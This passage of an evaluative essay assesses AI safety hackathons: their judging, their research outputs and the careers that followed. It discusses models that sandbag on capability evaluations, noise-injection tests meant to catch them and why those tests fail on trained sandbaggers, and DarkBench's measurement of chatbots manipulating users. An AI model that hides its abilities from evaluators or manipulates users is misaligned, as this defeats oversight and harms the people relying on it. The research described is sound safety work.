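Six finalists are too few for the even split to show that AI made no difference. A three-three split would happen about a third of the time if AI had no effect, and about a quarter of the time if it doubled a team's odds of reaching the final. Scores for all 37 teams would be far more informative. METR planned to analyse them but does not seem to have published any results.

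Dropouts could also bias the comparison. Someone who came to try the newest tools and was assigned to the side without AI had a good reason to leave, and The Decoder does not report how many people left. METR (2026) ran into this problem in a separate experiment that randomly assigned programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If the people who rely most on AI leave, those who remain on the side without AI are unusually good at working without it, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

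The tools have also improved a great deal since 2025. The judges were choosing the best product after half an hour of live demonstrations, so organisers would have learned little about research even from a clear win for one side.

### Good engineering, poor research

Kirgis and colleagues tested research more directly. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

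The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing their rented machines. The authors were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature, but they rejected both papers, giving them two and one out of six. Marks for the same paper could also differ by criterion. The paper on personas got three out of four for originality and one out of four for clarity.

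Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agents had reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first ones, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When reviews pointed out basic flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the study. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

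For judges, this suggests that a plausible idea is weak evidence of talent, since the agents had plausible ideas too. It is stronger evidence if a team noticed that its test was too small, abandoned a bad approach partway through the weekend, or worked out which of ten criticisms was fatal. Our engineer's page on her team's false first result would be good evidence of this kind.

The study covered only two questions, and the authors, who had already answered them in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but stronger models have come out since. The standard was also much higher than at a sprint. A paper that fails at a top conference could still do well against reports that newcomers wrote in two days, so judges can't assume that they will recognize agents' work by its weak research.

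Organisers also can't safely leave the scoring to AI. In the same study, the agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers. One tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the agents' own reviewer rejected every version through about 15 rounds of revision. The human experts rejected both final papers too, but the agents' reviewer may simply reject everything. The AI reviews did find many of the flaws the experts considered most serious, but listed them among minor complaints. A judge could use such a review as a list of questions for the team and still decide the score herself.

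### Rules on using AI

It is unclear how far weekend sprints have changed their rules on AI, but longer contests offer some examples. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) encourage contestants to use language models and ask them to say how much of the code and text an AI wrote. Contestants who are unsure why their code works must say so, and must label any AI explanation they have not checked. Judges may skip an entry if they notice dubious claims stated with confidence.

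This is better than a ban, which organisers could not enforce on people working at home. It also rewards teams for separating what they know from what a model generated, a habit that research needs. MITRE, an American research organisation, is more cautious in a security contest. It allows AI-written code but advises against relying on it, because writing secure software requires a full understanding of the program.

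*Judging Criteria*, the rules of a contest for tools that help people weigh evidence, requires entries to be meaningfully better than what a careful investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produces on the same question. Judges find out what the agent produces first. They are also told to run the tools themselves and to prefer a clear method to a polished prototype. This standard is reasonable for prizes of up to $50,000, but at a sprint for newcomers it could exclude the people the event is meant to find, since someone learning the basics may not beat an agent in two days. Sprint organisers could still run an agent on their own starter ideas beforehand, so that judges recognise its standard answer.

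Judges can't easily verify that a team's disclosure is honest, and a dishonest team would lose little by omitting it. A conversation is harder to fake, so judges could ask each member of a promising team why they chose their test, what they tried and dropped, and what result would have changed their minds. Ten-minute interviews with each of the 22 teams in the top tenth of the June sprint would have taken less than four hours and shown who on each team did the thinking.

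## What the weekends have produced

Most teams stop working on their project once judging ends. Their report stays online, often with its code, and they return to their jobs or degrees. A few teams continue, and their work may become a forum post, a benchmark that other researchers can run, a workshop poster or a conference paper. These outputs receive very different levels of scrutiny. A weekend report may have been read only by the sprint's judges, whereas a paper at a leading conference has been accepted by reviewers who make no allowance for beginners.

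### Why 22 papers from 485 reports is not a conversion rate

By November 2025, Apart Research counted 485 reports and 22 peer-reviewed papers. Early in 2026, Apart still reported 22 papers on its Meetup page, although its count of sprints had risen to 55. The ratio of papers to reports is 4.5 per cent, and a funder might conclude that one weekend report in 22 becomes a paper.

The main problem is that some of the papers may not have begun as weekend reports. The Meetup page credits all 22 to the sprints, but in November Apart listed them as the work of its 105 fellows. One of Apart's research highlights is a critique of the cybersecurity tests Meta used on its Llama models, and Apart doesn't trace it to any sprint. A single paper can also draw on several reports.

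Even a paper that started at a sprint usually needed months of further work, with supervision and computing time, in the Studio or the Fellowship. So the ratio reflects those programmes, and how many people they had room for, as much as it reflects the weekends.

But timing lowers the figure, because reports from autumn 2025 count in the 485 even though they had no chance of becoming papers by November. Apart separately mentions at least four papers by former participants at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and its workshops, and it is unclear whether the 22 include these. It is also unclear how many of the 22 are workshop papers, which usually face lighter review.

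Apart could settle most of this by publishing which sprint report, if any, led to each of the 22 papers. Until then, following individual projects is more useful.

### The neuron that predicts "an"

At one of Apart's early interpretability hackathons, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo looked for the part of GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model, that was responsible for writing "an" instead of "a". A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, so to write "an" it needs some information about the next word before writing it.

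They first had to find a sentence that made the model write "an", which was surprisingly hard. In the one that worked, someone picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree and picks something there. GPT-2 gave "an" a 64 per cent probability of coming next. When they changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, "a" became more likely than "an".

They then used a technique called activation patching, which resembles swapping parts between a working machine and a faulty one:

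1. Run the apple sentence and save the activity inside the model.
2. Run the lemon sentence, but replace the activity of one part with the value saved from the apple sentence.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves back towards "an".

Patching whole layers pointed to layer 31, near the model's output. Miller and Neo then patched that layer one neuron at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone restored 50 per cent of the difference between the two sentences. Patching the entire layer restored 49 per cent, so the layer's thousands of other neurons added nothing on balance.

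Neo submitted the report, under the name clementneo, as *We Discovered An Neuron*, 93 seconds before the deadline. It was the judges' first choice. Five ratings averaged 4.4 out of 5 for reproducibility but 2.8 for both generality and relevance to safety. These marks seem fair, since knowing how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" doesn't make anyone safer. The project's value lay in showing that the method could work on single neurons.

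One judge, Neel Nanda, was an interpretability researcher who had written the software library the team used. He had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to neurons before, and was surprised that it worked so cleanly. He found the patching convincing and the rest of the evidence weaker. In one test, for example, the team had reversed the neuron's activity instead of setting it to zero, which is the usual check. He also suggested looking at which words the neuron's output favours, asked how many other things they had tried, and encouraged them to write a blog post.

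Miller and Neo had answered "maybe" to the entry form's question about whether they wanted to publish, but they did extend the work. They ran about ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text through the model and found that whenever the neuron was very active, "an" was the model's top prediction. They also made the comparison Nanda had suggested and found that the neuron's output matched "an" far better than it matched other words. Some of the new results were less clear-cut. "An" occurred 12,000 times in the text, but the model ranked it first only 1,500 times. A neuron that seemed to predict "though" also predicted "however".

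The resulting post, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, has 143 votes on LessWrong, the most of the 13 posts listed in *Alignment Jam* (Kran, 2023), a tag page for posts from the hackathons. About half of the 13 are announcements, talks or the organisers' own summaries. The posts by participants have between 21 and 143 votes, which is a respectable reception, but there are only about six of them, and Apart received more than 200 reports in the same period. Other teams may have posted without using the tag.

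Miller was already working as an engineer in alignment research, and Neo was in his third year of university, so the project is weak evidence that a sprint can turn an outsider into a researcher in two days. It is better evidence that two capable people can get a real result in that time if the question is narrow and someone else has already built the tools.

### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

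Suppose a company has promised to add expensive safeguards to any model that can help design a biological weapon. It tests a new model with difficult biology questions, and the model does badly. The model may not know the answers, or it may be deliberately giving wrong ones, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do this to avoid regulation, and a future model might do it for reasons of its own.

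In June 2024, Apart and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, held a hackathon on detecting deception. It had 189 participants and 21 entries, according to *Finding Deception in Language Models*. Cameron Tice, then a recent biology graduate, led a team that included Philipp Alexander Kreer, a particle physicist at the Technical University of Munich.

The team guessed that sandbagging is more fragile than the ability it hides. A sandbagging model is able to answer a question correctly but has to do something extra to avoid doing so. Slight random damage to the model may break that extra part first. In *AI Alignment*, a set of slides on AI and particle physics, Kreer called sandbagging a "shallow property" and connected the test with singular learning theory, which uses geometry and ideas from physics to explain how networks learn. He used the theory as an intuition and left open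 whether anyone could apply it to real models.

The test itself is simple. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. The tester adds a random amount to each one:

*w*′ = *w* + *ε*, where *ε* is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*

The tester then measures accuracy, increases *σ*, and measures again. An ordinary model gets steadily worse as *σ* grows. If a model's accuracy rises before it collapses, that is a warning sign of sandbagging. The tester doesn't need to know where in the network the sandbagging happens or write out correct answers to train the model on.

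On multiple-choice questions, adding noise can raise a model's score without restoring any hidden ability. A model that deliberately avoids the right answer to four-option questions might score 10 per cent. Adding enough noise to destroy the model completely would make it guess at random, raising its score to 25 per cent. That rise would still be a sign of sandbagging, but only a score clearly above 25 per cent would show that hidden ability had come back.

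By the end of the weekend, the team had detected sandbagging in two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3 small. According to a later comment on the hackathon's results, the method also worked on models trained to underperform. The method still couldn't recover a model's full ability, so the team was developing it as a warning sign of sandbagging.

The work reached the main track of NeurIPS in 2025 as Tice, Kreer and colleagues' *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Its ten authors are the five from the weekend and five who joined later, including Neo, from the neuron project, and Teun van der Weij, who had already published research on sandbagging. Tice worked about 40 hours over the weekend, and the conference came roughly a year and a half later.

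### Later tests of the noise method

A student on ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, reproduced the main effect for a final project. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 350 school mathematics problems. The student told the model to underperform and tried ten random draws of noise at five strengths. Some but not all of the draws restored its performance. The model usually sandbagged by skipping its reasoning and guessing, so the noise may mostly have made it reason again. More subtle sandbagging could be harder to disrupt.

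Fabien Roger, another of the NeurIPS paper's ten co-authors, also got mixed results. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, he added noise to a model's internal activity instead of its weights. This helped when he told a model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who can't count. It did very little for a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. On 32 mathematics problems, noise didn't help at the usual setting, and at another setting even the best of 100 random draws helped only slightly. He called the results so far "lukewarm" but thought the approach deserved more research.

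*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) was the most demanding test. It came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, with the research organisation FAR.AI and one author from Anthropic. One team trained five models, some of which secretly underperformed, and another team had to identify which ones did. The second team classified only one model correctly, and only two after it was allowed to train the models.

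The researchers tried the noise method only after the contest. They divided a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. From a starting accuracy of 50 per cent, those ratios would mean rises to about 55 and 52 per cent.

The gap is probably real but too small to be much use. The ratio varied a lot from task to task, by about 0.12 on sandbagged tasks. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a normal one only about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. Choosing the best of several noise levels also tends to push the ratio above 1 by luck, even for an honest model. Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise can't distinguish a model that deliberately underperforms from an honest one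 that the tester hasn't got the best out of. The ratio had typically been around 2 in models that were simply told to sandbag.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) compared noise with other ways of recovering hidden ability. The table gives the accuracy of models instructed to underperform on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. Fine-tuning here means low-compute extra training on a few correct answers.

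| Model | No intervention | With noise | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% | 74% |

Noise helped three of the four models, and all three then scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But it matched fine-tuning only on Qwen, and its results for Llama varied by about 19 points between trials. On two password-locked models, noise reached less than 16 per cent, whereas simply putting five worked examples in the prompt reached 58 and 51 per cent. Niyigaba and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had little reason to seek the best results from noise, but their results fit the earlier ones.

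So noise seems to work fairly often on models told to underperform and poorly on models trained to do it. People most fear a model that decides for itself to hide an ability, and it is hard to say which group such a model would resemble more. It may be closer to the models told to underperform if it has to reason its way to a wrong answer each time. The test also requires access to the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out, so outsiders who can only query a model can't use it.

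### Did Anthropic and the AI Security Institute use it?

Apart told donors in November 2025 that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had used its work, but didn't say which work. The claim is true in a limited sense for the sandbagging project, because researchers from both organisations adapted its method and tested it in the study by Taylor and colleagues. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes that study as an evaluation of ten detection methods.

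They found this one unreliable and recommended training on correct examples instead. There seems to be no public evidence that either organisation relies on noise when it evaluates its own or other companies' models, and Apart may have had a different project in mind. Still, a government institute took the idea seriously enough to find out where it fails, which is a considerable achievement for a weekend's work and more attention than most academic papers get.

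### DarkBench

Apart's best-known paper is about chatbots that manipulate their users. Designers use the term "dark patterns" for tricks that steer people against their own interests, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced 660 prompts to measure how often language models do something similar. The prompts test for six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, pretending to be the user's friend, and changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to rephrase it.

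DarkBench tested 14 models and used three of them to label all the answers, including their own. These three found a dark pattern in 48 per cent of conversations, ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The most common was changing a text's meaning, at 79 per cent, and the rarest was sycophancy, at 13 per cent. The prompts were written to provoke this behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it happens in everyday use. The labelling models may also have been biased, since the one from Google's Gemini family was more lenient than the other two when judging favouritism by Gemini models.

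DarkBench originated in Apart's sprints, according to its acknowledgements. An intermediate version by Nguyen, Kundu and Jawhar, *Benchmarking Dark Patterns in LLMs*, had 392 questions and covered two models, which graded themselves and each other. It built on a 2024 project about ChatGPT by Park and others. Nguyen, Kundu and Jawhar all appear on the final paper, along with a Jinsuk Park. The final version used more prompts and covered 14 models, and human experts checked the labels.

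The International Conference on Learning Representations accepted the paper in 2025, and Kran and colleagues presented it as a talk, which Apart says places it in the top 1.8 per cent of accepted papers. Liu, Jing and colleagues later extended the benchmark in *DarkBench+* because they thought existing benchmarks covered too few categories and overlooked risks specific to newer models.

DarkBench is good evidence that a sprint can start a strong paper, but what it shows about newcomers is less clear. Esben Kran, who ran Apart at the time, was one of the main authors, and Apart paid for the computing. Few weekend teams get the head of the organisation as a co-author, so the project is a poor guide to how far a team can get with ordinary support.

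### Seven weeks from sprint to poster

The AI Manipulation hackathon of 9 to 11 January 2026 gave teams a much quicker way to reach researchers than a paper at a major conference, which normally takes many months. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report 70 projects from more than 500 participants in 26 countries, though with five to a team, 70 projects would account for at most 350 people. They had arranged that the top teams could present posters at a workshop on AI manipulation in Paris on 26 February, 46 days after the hackathon ended.

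Apart Research advertised guaranteed acceptance at the workshop for the top teams, with an asterisk after "guaranteed". A poster therefore mainly shows that the sprint's judges liked the project. A CV reader could easily mistake it for the result of an independent review, so participants should describe it accurately.

For a newcomer, though, a poster session may be more useful than the line on her CV. Our robotics engineer could spend an afternoon explaining her faulty robot arm to people who study the same problem, and learn by evening whether the idea is worth another six months of work. A conference reviewer would take much longer to tell her, and she couldn't ask questions. But she would have to get to Paris. Organisers who want to keep the route open to people in Harare or Mérida should pay for their travel or hold part of the session online.

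Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues judged that the format worked well and produced valuable contributions in neglected areas. They proposed the same arrangement for the biosecurity sprint, with posters from three teams. Because they were describing their own event to a workshop they hoped would accept their proposal, it would help to hear from the Paris workshop's other participants whether they learned anything from the posters.

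### What an ordinary report contains

Most teams win nothing, and organisers rarely write about them. *Finding Deception in Language Models* describes eight of the 21 entries, so even its honourable mentions are from the better half. The honourable mentions are still closer to a typical entry than the sandbagging project is.

One team had GPT and Claude models play 500 games of Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly work together against the rest. The models did no better than players choosing at random, and the team concluded that the models were incapable of deceiving as a group. Running 500 games in a weekend is impressive, but the conclusion goes too far, because the models may have misunderstood the rules or might have done better with different instructions.

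The third-place team asked whether someone could detect a model's lies without seeing inside it. The team collected 1,200 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that deceptive answers took longer to arrive and used a different number of tokens. The idea is clever because anyone can measure response time. But longer answers take longer to generate, and response times depend on how busy the company's servers are. The team would have to rule out both explanations before anyone could use the method, and that work could take much longer than the original experiment.

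Other teams applied a known technique to a new problem. One looked for strings of text that would make a model more truthful, similar to the strings people use to break a model's safety training. Another tried to control deception by altering a model's internal activity, and found that the results depended heavily on the dataset and prompt format. A third team adapted a dataset to cover lies of omission, in which every statement is true but something important is missing.

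Apart Research received 11 projects from 34 participants at a hackathon on testing AI in December 2022. One winning team looked for tasks that larger models do worse than smaller ones, and tried counting letters, following chains of premises and solving equations. It found some sign of the effect in one task. In another, performance fell as models got larger and then recovered.

A typical report of this kind has a reasonable question, one or two models, a few hundred examples and a conclusion somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Few specialists would change their minds because of it. It can still be a good first piece of research, because its author had to turn a vague worry into something she could measure. Judges could help with the overstatement by telling each team which sentence of its conclusion they didn't believe, and why. Nanda's comments on the neuron project are a good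 example, and even much shorter comments would help a team that won nothing.

### Useful pilots or noise?

The argument for running many small projects is that good questions are hard to recognise in advance. An outsider can spend a weekend on an idea that will probably fail, while a senior researcher with a reputation to protect may not be willing to give it a month. The best projects fit this argument fairly well. Nanda had not seen any serious attempt to patch single neurons, and Kran and colleagues knew of no earlier measurement of dark patterns in language models. Tice's team found a new way to test for sandbagging before most of the people who knew the subject well were involved.

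The odds are also better than they look. Suppose only one report in 50 contains an idea worth months of further work. A sprint with 70 reports then has a 76 per cent chance of producing at least one:

1 − 0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 0.76

The judges still have to notice such a report. If they do so only 60 per cent of the time, which is roughly what three judges per project might manage, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 57 per cent. Careful reading therefore adds a good deal to the value of a sprint, and takes far less effort than attracting another 70 teams.

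Experts have little time to read the reports. If three judges each spent half an hour on every report, Apart's 485 reports would take about 730 hours, or 18 working weeks for one person. Many reports also overlap. For example, two of the eight described from the deception hackathon were about sandbagging.

False results are a more serious problem. Suppose 21 teams each make five comparisons and treat a result as real if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. Even if none of the effects exists, about five of the 105 comparisons will appear to succeed. Judges prefer striking results, so some of these false results will probably end up among the winners. Researchers who read only the winning reports will not see the failed comparisons that would have made them suspicious.

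Real effects can also look larger in a weekend project than they are, because teams test the easiest case first. The sandbagging method looked strong on two small models instructed to underperform, but much weaker when specialists tried it on models trained to hide their abilities. Research normally develops this way, but most weekend projects have had no follow-up study, so their results are best treated as suggestions.

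The case for sprints as a source of research rests on a handful of successes, and anyone can find a few good projects among hundreds. The case would be stronger if organisers kept a public list of what every team tried, including what failed. Readers could then answer Nanda's question about how many things a team had tried, and later teams could avoid repeating failed approaches.

Organisers could also ask three specialists to read 20 reports drawn at random from the 216 handed in at the Global South sprint, with the authors' names removed. Each specialist could then say independently which reports taught them something or deserved another month of work. This would take each of them about ten hours.

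## From weekend project to a job in AI safety

Suppose the judges like our robotics engineer's page on her team's false first result, and Apart invites the team to continue. She can no longer put off deciding whether to commit at least ten hours a week for several months, usually without pay and with no promise of a job at the end.

After a hackathon, Apart's Studio helps a team write up its weekend project and plan a larger one. Apart's Fellowship then helps the team carry out the plan and publish a paper.

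### From the Studio to the Fellowship

According to Apart Research's guide to its fellowships, *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, the top 5 to 20 per cent of projects are usually invited to the Studio, and about 40 per cent of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship. So roughly two to eight of every 100 submitted projects reach the Fellowship. At those rates, the 216 reports from the Global South sprint would lead to between 11 and 43 invitations and between 4 and 17 Fellowship projects.

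The Studio has two steps, according to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*. The team first spends about two weeks turning its report into a blog post or something similar that strangers can follow. This post is also the team's application for the second step, about four weeks of writing a research proposal. For our engineer, the first step would mean explaining how an AI agent removed the speed limit on a robot arm. The second might mean planning a study of whether agents also remove safety limits on other machines, and estimating what the study would cost.

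Participants get templates and video tutorials, book their own feedback sessions, and fill in a short progress form every week. Apart describes the Studio as self-driven, so a team that waits for instructions will probably get little out of it.

The Fellowship lasts 12 to 24 weeks and gives each team a research project manager, who helps keep the work on track. Fellows also get computing time, access to commercial models, closer contact with research advisers, and help with grant applications and conference travel. They are lead authors on their papers and can list Apart as their affiliation, which is useful for people without a university affiliation.

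Apart Research relies on its project managers to avoid a shortage of mentors, so outside experts play a small part in most of these projects. This lets Apart take on more teams, but choosing a good question is one of the hardest parts of research, and a project manager may not know the subject well enough to tell a team that its question is bad.

At the minimum of ten hours a week, a Fellowship takes 120 to 240 hours, or three to six weeks of full-time work. Apart advertises 10 to 30 hours a week, so some fellows do much more. The Fellowship pays no stipend by default. Our engineer can live on her salary while she takes part, but a graduate without a job may have to find a grant or drop out.

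Apart also runs fellowships for partner organisations. Participants spend about 16 weeks on a question the partner has chosen, and the partner's researchers mentor them directly. Some of these fellowships recruit through a hackathon, but others take applications, so some fellows never attend a sprint. Applicants to the Heron AI Security Fellowship, which Apart helps to run, choose a project and share a sample of their work.

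A sprint can also lead to a programme run by another organisation. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues planned to invite top teams from the biosecurity sprint either to Apart's Fellowship or to a fast track for a fellowship at CBAI, which sponsored the DNA screening track.

### Why Apart wants most people to leave

Apart Research calls it "a feature" that some participants leave after a sprint or the Studio. It had about four full-time staff in November 2025 and said it was working at capacity, so it could not have supervised hundreds of teams. According to the Studio guide, the research proposal is optional and may not suit everyone's circumstances.

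Leaving early can be good for participants too. If our engineer finds out in the Studio that she dislikes writing research proposals, she has lost only some evenings, when she might otherwise have found out a year into a doctorate.

A count of the people who leave mixes good exits with bad ones. One person leaves because she has learned that research bores her, and another because an employer has already hired her. A third would have made a good researcher, but her teammates lost interest and she didn't want to continue alone. Apart should be happy about the first two exits and try to prevent the third. It may invite reliable people to join another team even if their own proposal fails, which is a partial remedy. A form asking everyone who leaves why they are leaving and what they plan to do next would show how often that remedy is needed.

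### What the 30 placements mean

Apart published similar totals twice in 2025, in a mid-year funding appeal and a November post to donors.

| | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint participants | over 3,500 | over 5,000 |
| People in the Studio since December 2024 | 40 | 45 |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 |
| Placements | 26 | 30 |

The 30 placements were at more than 20 organisations. That is about one placement for every 170 of the 5,000 participants, or 0.6 per cent. At most about 2,900 of those participants were on a team that submitted a report, and for them the rate would be at least 1 per cent. Apart's total also probably counts people once for each sprint they entered. If the average person took part one and a half times, the total represents about 3,300 people.

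Recent growth also lowers the rate. The November sprint had more than 1,000 participants and was still running when Apart published the total, so nobody could yet have found a job through it. The mid-2025 figures give a rate of 0.7 per cent.

Apart doesn't say that all 30 people placed were fellows, and it credits at least one job largely to a hackathon project. The Fellowship's placement rate would be 29 per cent if all 30 were among the 105 fellows, but 19 per cent if ten of them had never been fellows.

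The table also can't describe a single group of people moving through the stages, because more people have been fellows than have been in the Studio. The Fellowship was already running in 2023, when Apart Research reported 24 fellows, ten of whom had finished their research. The Studio opened only in late 2024. If 40 per cent of its 45 participants went on to the Fellowship, about 18 fellows came from the Studio and the other 87 came by another route.

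Some fellows had also joined too recently to have found a job. Apart Research reported 36 new fellows in the previous three months on its homepage, *From Idea to Impact*, at a time when it had run 42 sprints. If the 105 include these 36, only 69 had joined earlier. The 26 placements counted in mid-2025 are 25 per cent of all 105, but would be 38 per cent of those 69.

Apart doesn't seem to update its figures together, either. Its count of fellows was the same in November as in the middle of the year, although the Fellowship had continued, so one of the two counts is probably out of date.

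Apart's list of job placements in 2025 covered a broad range of employers, including METR, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, a group working on AI and animals, and a company that had not yet been publicly announced. Four placements were at Martian, which was building an interpretability team. Apart listed places on training programmes such as MATS separately. The total doesn't show how many of the jobs were full-time, how long people stayed, or how much of their work was about safety.

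But Apart Research has probably missed some placements. It admits that it collected little data on people who took part at local sites, and reports that organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere know of several career moves that followed its events. Local organisers are often the only people who know what became of their participants, so Apart could ask each of them once a year for a short list of these moves.

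After these corrections, about one in a hundred people who worked on a project later had a job that Apart counts, as did perhaps 20% to 40% of the fellows who had time to look for one. These are rough guesses, which Apart could replace with real rates by following everyone who entered in one year and publishing how many reached each stage.

### Five people who changed careers

Sami Jawhar was a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics when he took part in Code Red, a hackathon where participants wrote tasks for METR. He then joined METR's technical staff, a move that Apart Research attributes largely to the event. He also worked on DarkBench. His Hugging Face profile lists him as a co-author of METR's 2025 paper on time horizons. He isn't on METR's current list of technical staff, so he may have left or taken a different role.

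Jawhar's is probably the clearest case of a sprint leading to a job. METR needed people who could build good tasks, and he showed that he could. But METR's offer to buy tasks was open to anyone, so he might have impressed the same people without a hackathon. The event gave him a deadline and a chance to talk to METR's staff.

Before moving into AI safety, Philip Quirke was a software architect, business analyst and coach for software teams, and managed up to 30 people, according to his profile at the research organisation FAR.AI. In his testimonial for Apart Research, he describes himself as "an IT professional with zero AI experience" who became a research lead in less than two years. Apart credits him with five papers and $90,000 in grants. He worked at FAR.AI as a research project manager and is now at Martian.

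Quirke had no experience in AI, but he knew a great deal about running technical projects, and FAR.AI hired him to do that. His story is encouraging for experienced people, who may need to learn only the part of the job that is new to them, but it is a less useful guide for students without such experience. Martian has also run a fellowship with Apart and may have found some of its four hires through the fellowship.

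Cameron Tice led the weekend project on using noise to detect sandbagging. According to Apart, he said his life changed the moment he applied for the hackathon. He later co-founded Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, that studies how training can make models safer from the start. He still posts the group's research.

The hackathon may well have turned Tice towards AI safety, but he needed help from several other organisations to become the head of a research group. According to Geodesic's funding application, he was a Marshall Scholar, a very competitive award for Americans to study in Britain. He took a research degree at Cambridge and worked as a research manager at ERA, another AI safety fellowship. In its launch announcement, Geodesic Research thanked its parent organisation, Meridian Impact, for help in starting up, a fund for its seed money, and ERA for connecting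 two colleagues to the team.

Zainab Ali Majid worked in digital forensics, the investigation of computers after a crime or a break-in. She used what she learned in the Fellowship to move into AI security, and by November 2025 she had founded a company, Asymmetric Security. "All of my work in AI security traces back to my involvement with Apart", she writes in her testimonial. That is a strong claim, because her old field was close enough to AI security that she could have moved without help, and many security specialists have had to learn about AI in the past few years anyway. Majid can judge this better than anyone else, but even she can't know what she would have done otherwise.

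Luke Marks estimates that the Fellowship gave him "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress" on the way to a research fellowship at Anthropic. By his account, he would have reached the same point without it, but later, so its value is the extra work he can do in that time. That may still be a lot if AI is advancing quickly. The Anthropic fellowship is itself a training programme rather than a permanent job.

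Apart's other success stories overlap with these. Prithvi Shahani, who was on Tice's weekend team, got a position at Anthropic. Clement Neo, the student from the neuron project and later a co-author of Tice's paper, was a research engineer at Singapore's AI safety institute by mid-2025. Perhaps capable people meet at these events and help each other's careers. If so, a sprint's effect depends heavily on who is on the same team, and organisers should take even more care in forming teams.

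### Would they have got there anyway?

Nobody doubts that these people changed careers. The harder question is how many of them needed Apart to do it.

People who reach the Fellowship have already shown unusual determination by giving up a weekend, finishing a report, and agreeing to work for months without a stipend. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, discusses a survey of MATS alumni in which 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. This concern is at least as serious for Apart, whose fellows normally work without a stipend, though working ten hours a week alongside a paid job is a smaller sacrifice than working unpaid for several months.

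Apart then selects the best of these people, which can produce a high placement rate by itself. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sprint participants would find a job in AI safety within two years without further help. The organisers choose 50 participants for a fellowship and judge talent fairly well, so 15 of their choices would have found jobs anyway. Even if the fellowship teaches them nothing, 30 per cent of fellows will get jobs, compared with 5 per cent of all participants. That is close to the 29 per cent that Apart's figures seem to give.

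Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. Apart and ERA could both count Tice as a success, and Apart and Anthropic's fellowship could both count Marks. Others have gone from Apart to MATS or the ARENA training course. It is honest for each programme to claim credit, since each may have helped. But a funder who adds up placements across programmes will count some people more than once, and the last programme before the job will often look the most effective.

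A weakness of the testimonials is that they come from people who succeeded. Apart keeps a spreadsheet of its best case studies, which is unlikely to include a fellow who worked on a paper for five months, saw it rejected and went back to her old job. If there are three people like her for each success, a newcomer would want to know that before deciding whether to spend her evenings this way.

Thomas-Walters adds that a placement strengthens the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good, a condition programmes rarely consider. Suppose half of Apart's 30 people would have found similar jobs anyway, and employers had an equally good candidate for half of the remaining 15 jobs. Apart would then have added seven or eight people to the field, not 30. These proportions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

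Founders are partly an exception to this. Tice and Majid didn't take a vacancy from anyone. New organisations compete for funding, staff and customers, but they also create jobs for other people if they grow. This is one reason a few founders could matter more than all the other placements combined. A programme can also save employers time by showing them who is good, even if it adds nobody to the field.

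### The case of the mid-career engineer

Apart's best reply is that its remote, part-time programmes suit mid-career people who have few other ways in. Our engineer would have been a strong candidate for MATS, but she can't leave her job and family to spend ten weeks in Berkeley. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as their most complicated career transition, which suggests that even experienced people need more than motivation to get in.

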